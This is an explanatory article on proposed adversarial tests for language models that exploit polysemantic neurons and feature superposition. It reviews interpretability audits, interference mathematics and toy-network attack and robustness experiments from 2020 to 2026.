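# Adversarial tests for language models that target polysemantic neurons

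## Neurons, features and adversarial tests

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in a neural network that responds to two or more unrelated concepts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known case, a unit in an image model that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Language models seem to contain such units too, though researchers now disagree about how common they are. If two concepts share a unit, text about one might disturb how the model handles the other. A tester who knew about the sharing could then expose the disturbance with an ordinary question that has a checkable answer. Such tests are so far only a proposal. They draw on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, and on adversarial testing, the search for inputs that make a network fail.

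### What a neuron computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. A stack of layers updates these numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of thousands of neurons and works on one token at a time. Both add their output to the residual stream, and its final value at the last token determines the probabilities for the next token.

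A neuron, in this setting, is one hidden unit of an MLP. It computes a single number from the running state, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number back into the running state. Training settles the vector, which then stays the same for every text, so only the multiplier varies from token to token. In older designs, a neuron facing the running state $x$ adds

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}}$$

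The product $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ measures how far the running state points along the neuron's input direction. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the neuron adds either nothing or a positive multiple of $w_{\text{out}}$.

Most recent models have a gate as well. As Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, set out, a gated neuron takes two readings of the running state and adds

$$\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}}$$

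Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The first factor therefore controls how strongly the neuron responds, while the second can be positive or negative. If the gate reading is 3, Swish turns it into about 2.86, so an input reading of 2 gives an activation of about 5.7 and an input reading of −2 gives about −5.7. If the gate reading is −3, the same input readings give only about −0.3 and 0.3.

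A gated neuron can have a positive or negative activation, and when the activation is negative, the neuron adds its vector reversed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. It does this through negative activations, and an automatically written description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

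Small activations can matter too. Gerstner and Schütze studied a neuron in OLMo-7B whose output vector corresponds closely to the word "again". The neuron's most interpretable cases, such as the "once" of "once again", came when the two values it multiplies were both negative, which happened about 17% of the time. The product was then positive, so the neuron pushed the model toward "again". A tool that logged only the largest activations would have missed these cases.

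When someone says that a neuron "responds" to a concept, they may mean either that the concept makes it fire or that the neuron adds a vector that pushes the model toward the concept. The John neuron fires on two topics with little in common and pushes the model toward the same name both times.

### Features that share space

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Researchers usually model it as a direction in the space of activations, with activations lying further along it when the property is more strongly present. The term is loosely defined. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and worked with the one that treats a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

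A thousand-dimensional space can contain at most a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles is far larger and grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, which forces some of their directions to overlap. This can be useful because most features are sparse, meaning that they are inactive on most texts. A given text usually has nothing to do with dogs or French, for example. The drawback is interference, which occurs when the activity of one feature changes the reading of another whose direction overlaps with it. The change is larger when the directions overlap more or the interfering feature is more active.

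A polysemantic neuron responds to more than one concept, like a bell that serves both the front door and the oven timer. The bell usually causes no trouble, because someone with a cake in the oven goes to the kitchen and someone expecting a guest goes to the door. Mistakes happen when a guest rings while the cake is half baked. Even then, the smell of the kitchen or a glance at the clock may correct the mistake. A network has similar clues, since many neurons usually carry information about the same concept.

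Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest mathematical case, two features stored in a single number. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the number is the first feature minus the second. A result of 1 means that only the first is present, −1 means only the second, and 0 means neither. If both are present, they cancel to 0 and are misread as "neither". When each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, this happens on average once in 10,000 inputs, a low error rate for storing two features in the space of one. But a tester can deliberately write an input that contains both.

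A neuron can also respond to two features that do not interfere with each other. Shi and colleagues start with two features that each have their own neuron and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so rotating them back recovers the original features. Polysemanticity is therefore distinct from superposition, and a neuron that fires on two concepts is not by itself evidence that the concepts interfere. A list of what makes each neuron fire is only a starting point for choosing which neurons to test.

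Researchers usually separate mixed features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of candidate features, only a few of which are used for any one token. According to the introductory site AISafety.info, the AI company Anthropic used SAEs in 2023 to break activations into parts that were easier to interpret than neurons, though some researchers doubted how useful the method would be. Doubts remain. An SAE can split one feature of the model into several. Shi and colleagues also cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Researchers need a separate experiment to show that the model uses a candidate feature found by an SAE.

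### Adversarial examples in images and in text

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model answer wrongly even though the right answer is clear. It is often an ordinary input with a small change. Robustness is a model's ability to keep answering correctly when its inputs are changed in this way. A model can be robust to one kind of change but not another. For example, it may handle spelling mistakes well but fail when an irrelevant sentence is added.

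Adversarial testing developed alongside image classifiers. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change thousands of them by amounts too small to see, using the gradient (the rate at which the model's error changes with each pixel) to choose the direction of each change. Attackers can also draw on an understanding of how the network works. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a classifier that told woks from frying pans partly by the food around them, so noodles pasted into the corner of a picture fooled it 45% of the time. The association is sensible but unreliable, since woks often do come with noodles. OpenAI also reported attacks that exploited overloaded feature detectors, and some of these attacks succeeded as often as 93% of the time. They are the nearest thing to a precedent for tests that target polysemantic neurons in language models, though they involved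 an older image model and the attacker could paste anything into the picture.

An attacker has much less freedom with text, because words change in discrete steps. No word is one percent of the way from "twelve" to "thirteen". A gradient may indicate a slight shift in the numbers that represent a word, but usually no real word matches the shifted numbers. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Concept Search* that such continuous changes seldom yield valid, coherent text.

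The other difficulty is that editing a text question may change the right answer, whereas a slightly altered picture of a wok is still a picture of a wok. For example, a train that leaves at three and travels for two hours arrives at five. Adding that the seats are green doesn't change the answer, but adding that the train waited an hour at a signal makes it unclear, because the two hours may or may not include the wait. A model that then answers six has not necessarily failed. Writers of adversarial text questions have to check each one for this problem, and an apparent failure sometimes turns out to be a badly written question.

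### The proposal and its premises

In the proposed test, the tester finds a neuron shared by unrelated concepts, writes a question that activates it through the concept irrelevant to the answer, and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose a neuron fires on both sailing and subtraction, and its vector pushes the model toward subtracting. The question is: "A shop has 14 lamps and receives 9 more. How many does it have?" The tester adds a sentence saying that the shop overlooks a harbour full of sailing boats. The right answer is still 23, but if the neuron interferes as suspected, the model should answer 5. A matched control instead adds a sentence of similar length and style that leaves the neuron inactive, such as one about a square full of market stalls. If the model fails with the boats and succeeds with the stalls, the shared neuron may be the cause, though boats and stalls differ in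 other ways too. A model would probably get a sum this easy right even with the sailing sentence, so real test items would have to be closer to the limit of what the model can do.

For the proposal to work, four things have to be true.

1. Shared neurons exist. This was close to common ground until recently. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire now disputes how common they are: Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neither result rules shared neurons out, and a model has so many neurons that even a small fraction could supply plenty of targets.

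2. Sharing can cause errors. Overlap alone does not guarantee them. As Lu and colleagues explain, a network can in theory recover overlapping features exactly, provided that few are active at once and there is no noise. In the small artificial networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, vulnerability to adversarial examples rose more than threefold as superposition formed. Those attacks changed the input numbers directly, however, and the paper declines to say how much of the vulnerability of real models has the same cause.

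3. Text alone can trigger the errors. A researcher with access to a model's insides can set any neuron to any value, but a test question has only words to work with. Part of this premise looks secure. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used short descriptions of neurons to write text that made them fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Making a neuron fire is still some way from changing an answer, because the rest of the network may outweigh it.

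4. Repair improves robustness. Training a model on the failed questions, paired with their correct answers, will probably fix those questions. The premise asks for more: fewer errors on new questions, with other wordings and preferably through other neurons, and no loss of ability elsewhere.

Each premise depends on the ones before it, so the proposal would fail if an early premise were false, even if all the later ones were true. The fourth premise has the least support.

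Repeated searches of the literature, up to December 2026, turned up no established benchmark of this kind and no study that trains a model on such questions. Three pieces of work come close. *Neuron coverage* adapts a software-testing measure of how much of a program the tests exercise. In its classic form, it counts a neuron as covered if any test input pushes the neuron's output above a chosen threshold. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) examines such measures for language models, but they record whether a neuron has fired without accounting for unrelated concepts that might share it. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) directly studies interference between distant concepts in language models and describes the resulting vulnerability as largely overlooked, but does not supply a standard set of test questions. Lu and colleagues come closest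 in purpose. They predict which combinations of concepts a model will get wrong. For example, a model that can name the author of *1984* and give George Orwell's year of birth may fail when one question requires both steps. Their predictions are based on the angles between whole directions in the running state, not on single neurons.

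## When a neuron counts as polysemantic

The first premise is that shared neurons exist. Several teams checked this by counting in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that most neurons have one main function, even in a model where earlier methods had found hardly any neurons that made sense. Better tools explain part of the change. The rest comes from how people use the word "polysemantic". It has at least four different meanings, and a test can exploit some of the things it describes much more easily than others.

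### Four things under one name

Some neurons fire on unrelated inputs. Anthropic (2023) described one in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. The arithmetic behind such a neuron is simple. Suppose the running state contains concept A with strength $s_A$ along direction $a$, and concept B with strength $s_B$ along direction $b$. Leaving everything else aside, the neuron's input reading is

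$$w_{\text{in}} \cdot x = s_A\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot a) + s_B\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot b)$$

If the two products in brackets are 0.8 and 0.6, then A alone at strength 3 and B alone at strength 4 both give a reading of 2.4. The neuron adds the same thing to the running state in both cases, so any information about which concept was present must be elsewhere in that state.

A neuron can also write unrelated concepts. Its output vector might be a sum such as $w_{\text{out}} = 0.7c + 0.7d$, where $c$ and $d$ push the model toward two unrelated concepts. The neuron then adds both whenever it fires, even when it fires on an appropriate input. To find out what a neuron writes, researchers often compare its output vector with the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token, and list the tokens the neuron promotes most.

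Some neurons respond to one broad concept and its offshoots. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" during training, and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch sprouting smaller branches. Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic, but probably wouldn't if they also saw the middle one.

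Finally, a word can have several senses without any neuron being polysemantic. "Bank" means a lender or the side of a river, but a model may handle the two senses with entirely different neurons. A neuron that fires on every "bank" responds to one thing, the word itself, so this doesn't make it polysemantic. People can write trick questions around ambiguous words without knowing anything about neurons.

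### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous polysemantic neuron is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, Google's image-recognition model from 2014. In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues presented it as mixing cats and cars arbitrarily. In October 2026 Cammarata took that back. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of opening the grid of images he had seen hundreds of times, wondering for a few seconds what one thing they might show, and seeing V shapes. Both a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle come to a point.

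If the neuron detects V shapes, it should fire on pointed things that are neither cats nor cars, which the "cats and cars" reading does not predict. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it fires on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes suppress it, and it does not fire on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The 2020 description also included cat legs, which only arguably form a V.

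The neuron is still useful to a tester. Head Topics reported that Cammarata revised his essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share. If a later part of the network uses the neuron's activation as evidence of a cat, a car can still produce false evidence. A tester who knows about the V can also try pool tables and bullet trains, which might have the same effect.

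Cammarata also withdrew the other main example from 2020, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. He and Olah had interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature across the dog neurons and later neurons recovering it. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, so the car feature is not stored in them and only contributes to some of them in the ordinary way.

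His evidence about lack of space seems to me harder to explain away than either reinterpretation.

Cammarata trained an updated InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small versions did not merge unrelated concepts, even though smaller networks should mix more if mixing comes from a shortage of neurons. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where the large versions had separate neurons for specific kinds. When he updated the architecture but kept the same size and training data, he could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer, compared with almost none before. Elhage and colleagues did see unrelated features share space in their toy networks, but most of those features were independent by design, so the networks had no similarities to group them by.

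### The John neuron

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (L28 n2760), which promotes "John" on prompts about password cracking and about the Gospels, is a different sort of hard case. Shone and Dunlap report that its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it pushes in only one direction. It is polysemantic if classified by its inputs but not if classified by its output. One could also say it has a single function, which is to promote "John" where "John" is likely to come next.

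A tester can use the neuron whichever description is right. Take the question "Which Gospel comes third in the New Testament?", to which the answer is Luke. If an added sentence about password cracking made the neuron fire while the model was producing its answer, the neuron would push the model toward John, a plausible wrong answer. The tester would have to keep the word "John" out of the added sentence, because a model may repeat a name it has just read. Activating the neuron without the name could be difficult, because it may fire only when the text is already leading up to "John", in which case a general remark about password cracking would leave it inactive.

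A neuron with a mixed output would cause a different kind of error. If its vector pushed toward both "John" and "copper", every ordinary question about the fourth Gospel would also push the model toward "copper", even without irrelevant text. This error would occur so often that training has probably removed it wherever it did much harm. Training puts less pressure on an error that occurs only when two topics appear together, if they rarely do.

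### How researchers count meanings

Most methods for counting a neuron's meanings start from the text that makes it fire. A researcher runs a large body of text through the model, keeps the passages that activate the neuron strongly, groups similar passages and has a language model describe each group. PRISM (Kopf et al., 2025) scores the result in two ways. A description score measures how well the descriptions pick out text that activates the neuron. A polysemanticity score compares the descriptions with one another, so a neuron with groups about sailing and harbours counts as less polysemantic than one with groups about sailing and subtraction. The comparison is needed because a clustering program set to find five groups will find five, even for a neuron that fires only on the word "bank". NeuronScope (2026) uses several language-model agents to split a neuron's activating text into separate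 meanings, describe each one, check the descriptions against the neuron's activations and revise them.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. Two patterns can be closely related.

Grouping the passages that activate a neuron by content can overcount its meanings. In a large language model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on web addresses in Base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) and on some Bengali. A program that groups passages by appearance would probably report three meanings, but when Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too. In another case, a tool assigned unrelated functions to a neuron about the Titanic because the tool examined only the text before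 each firing, while the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

The method can also miss meanings, especially if the researcher keeps only the strongest firings. The Titanic neuron, for example, fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines of the period. Those topics are related to the ship, but a second meaning could be unrelated, and the researcher might never see it if the neuron responds to it only weakly and rarely.

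### The audits of 2026

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He describes the audit as preliminary and says the numbers can change depending on how weak a firing the auditor counts and what the auditor regards as one thing, for example whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two. In small samples that he examined more closely, looking at strong firings, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures.

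Readers compared the 90% with a figure from 2023, when Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. thezvi rightly objects that the two numbers aren't comparable, because the older one comes from GPT-2 XL, a much earlier model. Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL and, according to Hindustan Times, estimates from a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons that about 70% have just one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points, far too small to explain the rise from 1.7%. Both counts used the same network, but the tools and the standard changed between them, and the two figures aren't enough to determine how much each change contributed.

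The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues is more systematic. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. Texts that look unrelated to a reader may have something in common in the network's computation, so they switched to grouping a neuron's firings by circuit, meaning which earlier neurons drove the firing and which later neurons used the result. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had either one mode or one that far outweighed the others in its effects. The rest had only a few modes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

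Circuits also help explain how a network distinguishes the meanings of a polysemantic neuron. The neuron adds the same vector, or its reverse, whichever meaning activates it, so the network needs information from other neurons that fire at the same time to tell two meanings apart. In the simplest arrangement, a later neuron fires only when the polysemantic neuron and a second, unambiguous one are both active, so it responds to only one of the meanings. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron's interactions with other components distinguish its roles, and they traced two cases in which a model distinguishes dissimilar meanings.

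One reported neuron activates mainly on text about Colorado and rarely on text about tornadoes. If its vector pushes toward the word "Colorado", a story about a tornado would normally do no harm, because nothing else in the text calls for the name of a state. A tester would therefore mention a tornado in a question that does call for one, such as "A tornado warning interrupted the geography quiz. Cheyenne is the capital of which state?" The answer is Wyoming, and neighbouring Colorado is an easy mistake. The control could use a flood warning instead, if floods don't activate the neuron.

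Modes mostly describe strong activations. To show that weak ones matter less, Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the others to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by just 2.9%. But that increase is an average over many tokens, so it can be small even if the model does badly on a few unusual questions, which are the ones a tester is looking for.

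The result also looks less striking in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the experiment didn't touch a "shared" expert that works on every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. A tester working on models like these shouldn't dismiss a neuron's weaker firings.

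*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons with SAE features, which researchers had adopted because neurons seemed too mixed. It finds that neurons are just as sparse a basis, which means roughly that describing the model's computation takes no more neurons than SAE features. It then introduces a method that traces circuits directly through neurons. A neuron in a small circuit for one task can still be polysemantic, because it can also belong to another circuit for an unrelated task. Testers can start by tracing the neurons that matter for a question, then look for other inputs that activate them.

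Shone and Dunlap judged whether a neuron was polysemantic by its output. They interpreted what neurons add with a tool they call the J-lens, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Their figure of about 1% or fewer covers cases where a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts *at once*. The John neuron would not count toward it, since it contributes "John" both times. The figure could therefore be low even if many neurons respond to unrelated inputs.

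They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes its effect on later layers easier to predict. Less encouragingly for testers, they found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A single neuron that fires for an irrelevant reason will therefore often have too little effect to change the answer. A follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", a fixed push that the context switches on. It reports that neurons chosen for steering worked about as well as trained steering methods. The pushes can evidently change behaviour when a researcher controls their size, but a tester who can only write prompts doesn't have that control.

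The results of all these audits depend on the text the auditors ran through the model. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks what text Goodfire used and suggests trying stranger material, such as gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. This matters especially for neuron-targeted tests, which combine concepts that rarely appear together. Ordinary text contains few such combinations, so an audit based on it may correctly describe each of a neuron's meanings but reveal little about what happens when two of them are active together.

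### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. If "iy" and "do it yourself" can count as one meaning, a determined reader could find a link between almost any two things, and the share of single-meaning neurons would approach 100% in any network.

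Cammarata had already written in the essay that he doesn't think much depends on what counts as one thing. He cares more about why things share a neuron, and his answer is that the network processes them similarly. Tigges and colleagues come closer to answering the objection. They agree that the label "polysemantic" can depend on where one draws a concept's boundaries, so they describe neurons by function and check whether a short description can predict what a neuron does.

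Prediction is a good check because an invented link would not have led anyone to the pool table. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, and even a vague description such as "something about boats" would do well against that. Imitating a neuron token by token is harder. When Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, they recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. A fair amount of what these neurons do is therefore missing from their descriptions. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% claim directly.

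Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reported, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee a complete picture, since its role can depend on which other neurons fire with it. Gaps in a description might be a source of surprising failures for testers to find, but they also mean that a model can pass every test written from the description and still fail because of a meaning nobody listed.

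Nanda is probably right that a stricter standard would lower the 90% figure, and Cammarata's own remarks about thresholds support this. But the label matters less for testing than for interpretability in general. If two things share a neuron because the network treats them as similar, the network may also confuse them.

### What each definition leaves to target

The most promising targets fire on unrelated inputs and write one clear concept, as the John neuron does. The tester knows which wrong answer to expect, and can take the interfering text from a topic far from the question, so that text is less likely to change the right answer. Nobody has published a count of such neurons. They could still be common under Cammarata's figures, because a neuron with one job can have two unrelated triggers and still fall within his 90%. There are also the 2% to 4% of poles he doesn't yet understand.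 Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles, so that share would be between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. Some of these will no doubt prove to have a single meaning that nobody has spotted.

Neurons that write two unrelated concepts are rarer, though they may not be negligible. inneratom-ai found that open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters need roughly 105,000 to 170,000 neurons per token. If 1% of those added an unrelated concept, every token would receive more than a thousand stray contributions, most presumably too small to matter. Interfering text would be little help in testing these neurons, because the relevant concept triggers the unwanted contribution by itself. A better test would be to ask the same question with the neuron switched on and off.

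Neurons that respond to a broad concept and its related offshoots seem to be common, but failures that involve them are hard to interpret. Because the concepts are related, an added sentence may mislead the model for reasons unrelated to the shared neuron. If a model mixes up two kinds of car, the neuron may be the cause, or the model may never have learned the difference. Switching the neuron off would help distinguish these explanations, because the model should give the right answer again if the neuron caused the error.

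An ambiguous word can spoil a test of a polysemantic neuron, even though the word is not the target. Suppose a sentence about a river bank leads a model to a wrong answer about lending. The tester can replace "bank" with "the water's edge" and check whether the neuron still fires. If it does and the error disappears, the word probably caused the error.

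## How shared representation can produce a wrong answer

Shared neurons are useful to a tester only if the sharing can change a model's answer, which is the second premise. The arithmetic behind such errors is simple, and researchers have observed the effect in small networks built for the purpose and, less directly, in image classifiers. There is less evidence for it in language models, and even less for errors that pass through a single neuron.

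### How small overlaps add up

Suppose the running state $x$ is a sum of features, where feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1. A later neuron can read feature $j$ by measuring how far the running state points along $v_j$. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result as

$$v_j \cdot x = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

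The first term is the strength of feature $j$ itself. The sum is the interference: each other active feature adds its own strength multiplied by its overlap with $j$. Features at right angles to $j$ contribute nothing because their overlap is zero.

On ordinary inputs the sum is small, because most features are inactive and most overlaps are slight. A network can discard small sums by subtracting a fixed amount, called a negative bias, from the reading before applying ReLU. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks learned such biases once they had packed in enough features.

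Suppose a target feature has a bias of −1 and eight unrelated features each overlap it by 0.15. If one of the eight is active at strength 1, the reading is 0.15 − 1 = −0.85, so the target correctly stays inactive. If all eight are active at strength 1, their contributions add up to 1.2, and the target fires at 0.2 even though nothing in the input is related to it.

This should almost never happen by accident. If each overlap were as likely to be negative as positive, all eight would be positive in only one of 256 cases, and a single negative one would lower the total to 0.9, which the bias cancels. The eight features also have to be active together. If each appears independently in 1% of texts, that happens in one of every ten million billion texts, so the error would not come up in training and be corrected. But a tester who knows the overlaps can choose eight features whose overlaps are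 all positive.

The bias also weakens the target's own signal. A target at strength 3 now reads as 2, and one below strength 1 reads as 0. This makes the model vulnerable just under the threshold. At strength 0.9 the target is silent, but one interfering feature can raise the value to 1.05 before the bias is applied, and the target fires. A tester therefore needs much less interference when the model is already close to the wrong reading.

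Interference can hide an active feature as well as make an inactive one appear active. Shi and colleagues describe three features stored in a plane, in directions 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −0.5. If only one feature is active, ReLU removes the negative readings of the other two, and the network recovers the active feature perfectly. If two are equally active, each reads at half its strength. If all three are equally active, they cancel exactly, and no decoder could distinguish the result from an input with no active features.

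How much overlap must a network tolerate? For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, a classical result called the Welch bound says that at least one pair must overlap by

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}$$

or more, ignoring the sign. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the figure is 0.20. Llama 3 8B scores about 128,000 possible tokens from a running state with 4,096 dimensions, which gives only 0.015. At that overlap, it would take 66 features at strength 1, all pushing the same way, to overcome a bias of −1. Real overlaps can be far larger than the minimum, but a wide model isn't forced to have large ones.

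Some overlap may even be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that they reinforce one another. If "beach" and "sand" usually appear in the same texts, it helps if one raises the reading of the other. But when a text mentions a beach made entirely of pebbles, "beach" can still raise the reading of "sand". This error comes from a sensible association, as when noodles caused a frying pan to be identified as a wok, and a tester could look for it without knowing about superposition.

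### Toy networks under attack

Elhage and colleagues' networks compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers, then reconstruct the list. Without superposition, the reconstructed value of the first feature depends on the inputs with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where each ε is a small number that comes from an overlap between features. An attacker can use all the ε entries at once by slightly raising the inputs with positive weights and slightly lowering those with negative weights.

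The attacks could change an input by at most a tenth of the average input's size. Attacks that followed the gradient worked badly at first, because the ReLU units in very sparse networks are at zero 99% of the time and so provide no gradient. Elhage and colleagues therefore calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and kept the most damaging one. The threefold rise in vulnerability comes from these calculated attacks, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

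That correlation could have another cause, since the networks with more superposition had also learned from sparser data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) went further by changing superposition and robustness in turn. Its toy networks had 20 dimensions in which to store 100 features. Gorton and Lewis first trained 30 networks on data in which features ranged from always present to present a tenth of the time. They attacked each network by adding a little noise, to get around a missing gradient, and then taking a single gradient step. Networks trained on sparser data stored more features and were more vulnerable to the attack.

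The curve had one dip, where features had settled into pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. Each feature then overlaps only with its opposite, and the overlap is negative, so ReLU removes the interference unless both features are active. Two networks with similar amounts of superposition can differ in how easy they are to attack.

Gorton and Lewis then used adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs constructed to make it fail, paired with the correct answers. Half the training loss came from clean inputs and half from attacked ones. At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the average overlap was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. This experiment is better evidence than the first because the data stayed the same. Elhage and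 colleagues had seen a similar effect, but they needed attacks 80% as large as the input to remove superposition completely.

The reduction may come partly from networks dropping features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the result over a narrower range of sparsity and found that the adversarially trained networks had dropped more features than the ordinary ones. In a second experiment, Elimadi made 70 of the 100 features one-thirtieth as strong as the other 30. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 at every sparsity tested, including two levels at which ordinary networks kept all 100.

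The set-up made this striking match likely. The permitted attack was a tenth of the average input size, which depends almost entirely on the strong features. At the paper's settings, that is about five times the largest value a weak feature can take, so an attacker can easily overwhelm a weak feature and the network has little to gain from storing it. The first experiment, in which all features were equally strong, is therefore the fairer test, and its effect was less clear-cut.

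Forgetting matters for the fourth premise, that repair improves robustness. If a language model stops confusing sailing with subtraction only because it has forgotten about sailing, the repair has not succeeded.

### The best attack on a small classifier

Stevinson and colleagues studied networks that choose an answer, which is closer to what a question tests. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network multiplies the input by a matrix $E$, which compresses it into a few hidden numbers, then scores each class $c$ by taking the dot product of those numbers with a vector $u_c$. With more classes than hidden numbers, the class vectors can't all be at right angles to each other.

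Because the right answer is the largest sum, the researchers could recalculate it after every attack. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the right answer didn't. People who write adversarial text questions also have to check that the right answer hasn't changed, usually by judgement.

Proposition 1 of the paper gives the best attack. Suppose the right class is $A$ and the attacker wants $B$. A change $\delta$ to the input alters the gap between the two scores by

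$$(u_B - u_A) \cdot E\delta = \delta \cdot E^{\top}(u_B - u_A)$$

If the length of the attacker's change $\delta$ is limited, this product is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $E^{\top}(u_B - u_A)$. In these networks, evidence for a class arrives along a hidden direction close to the vector that scores the class, so the best change to the evidence for any class $i$ is proportional to $u_i \cdot (u_B - u_A)$. The attacker should therefore alter the evidence for a third class whenever that class's vector has a nonzero dot product with $u_B - u_A$.

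One of the paper's examples has three classes in two dimensions. Class 1 has the vector (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1), and class 3 has (1, −1)/√2. The best attack for pushing the network from class 1 to class 2 changes the evidence for the three classes in the proportions −1, +1 and −1.41. The largest change is to class 3, which is neither the right answer nor the intended wrong one. If class 3 has the vector (1, 1)/√2 instead, the attack doesn't change the evidence for it at all, although both networks have two dimensions.

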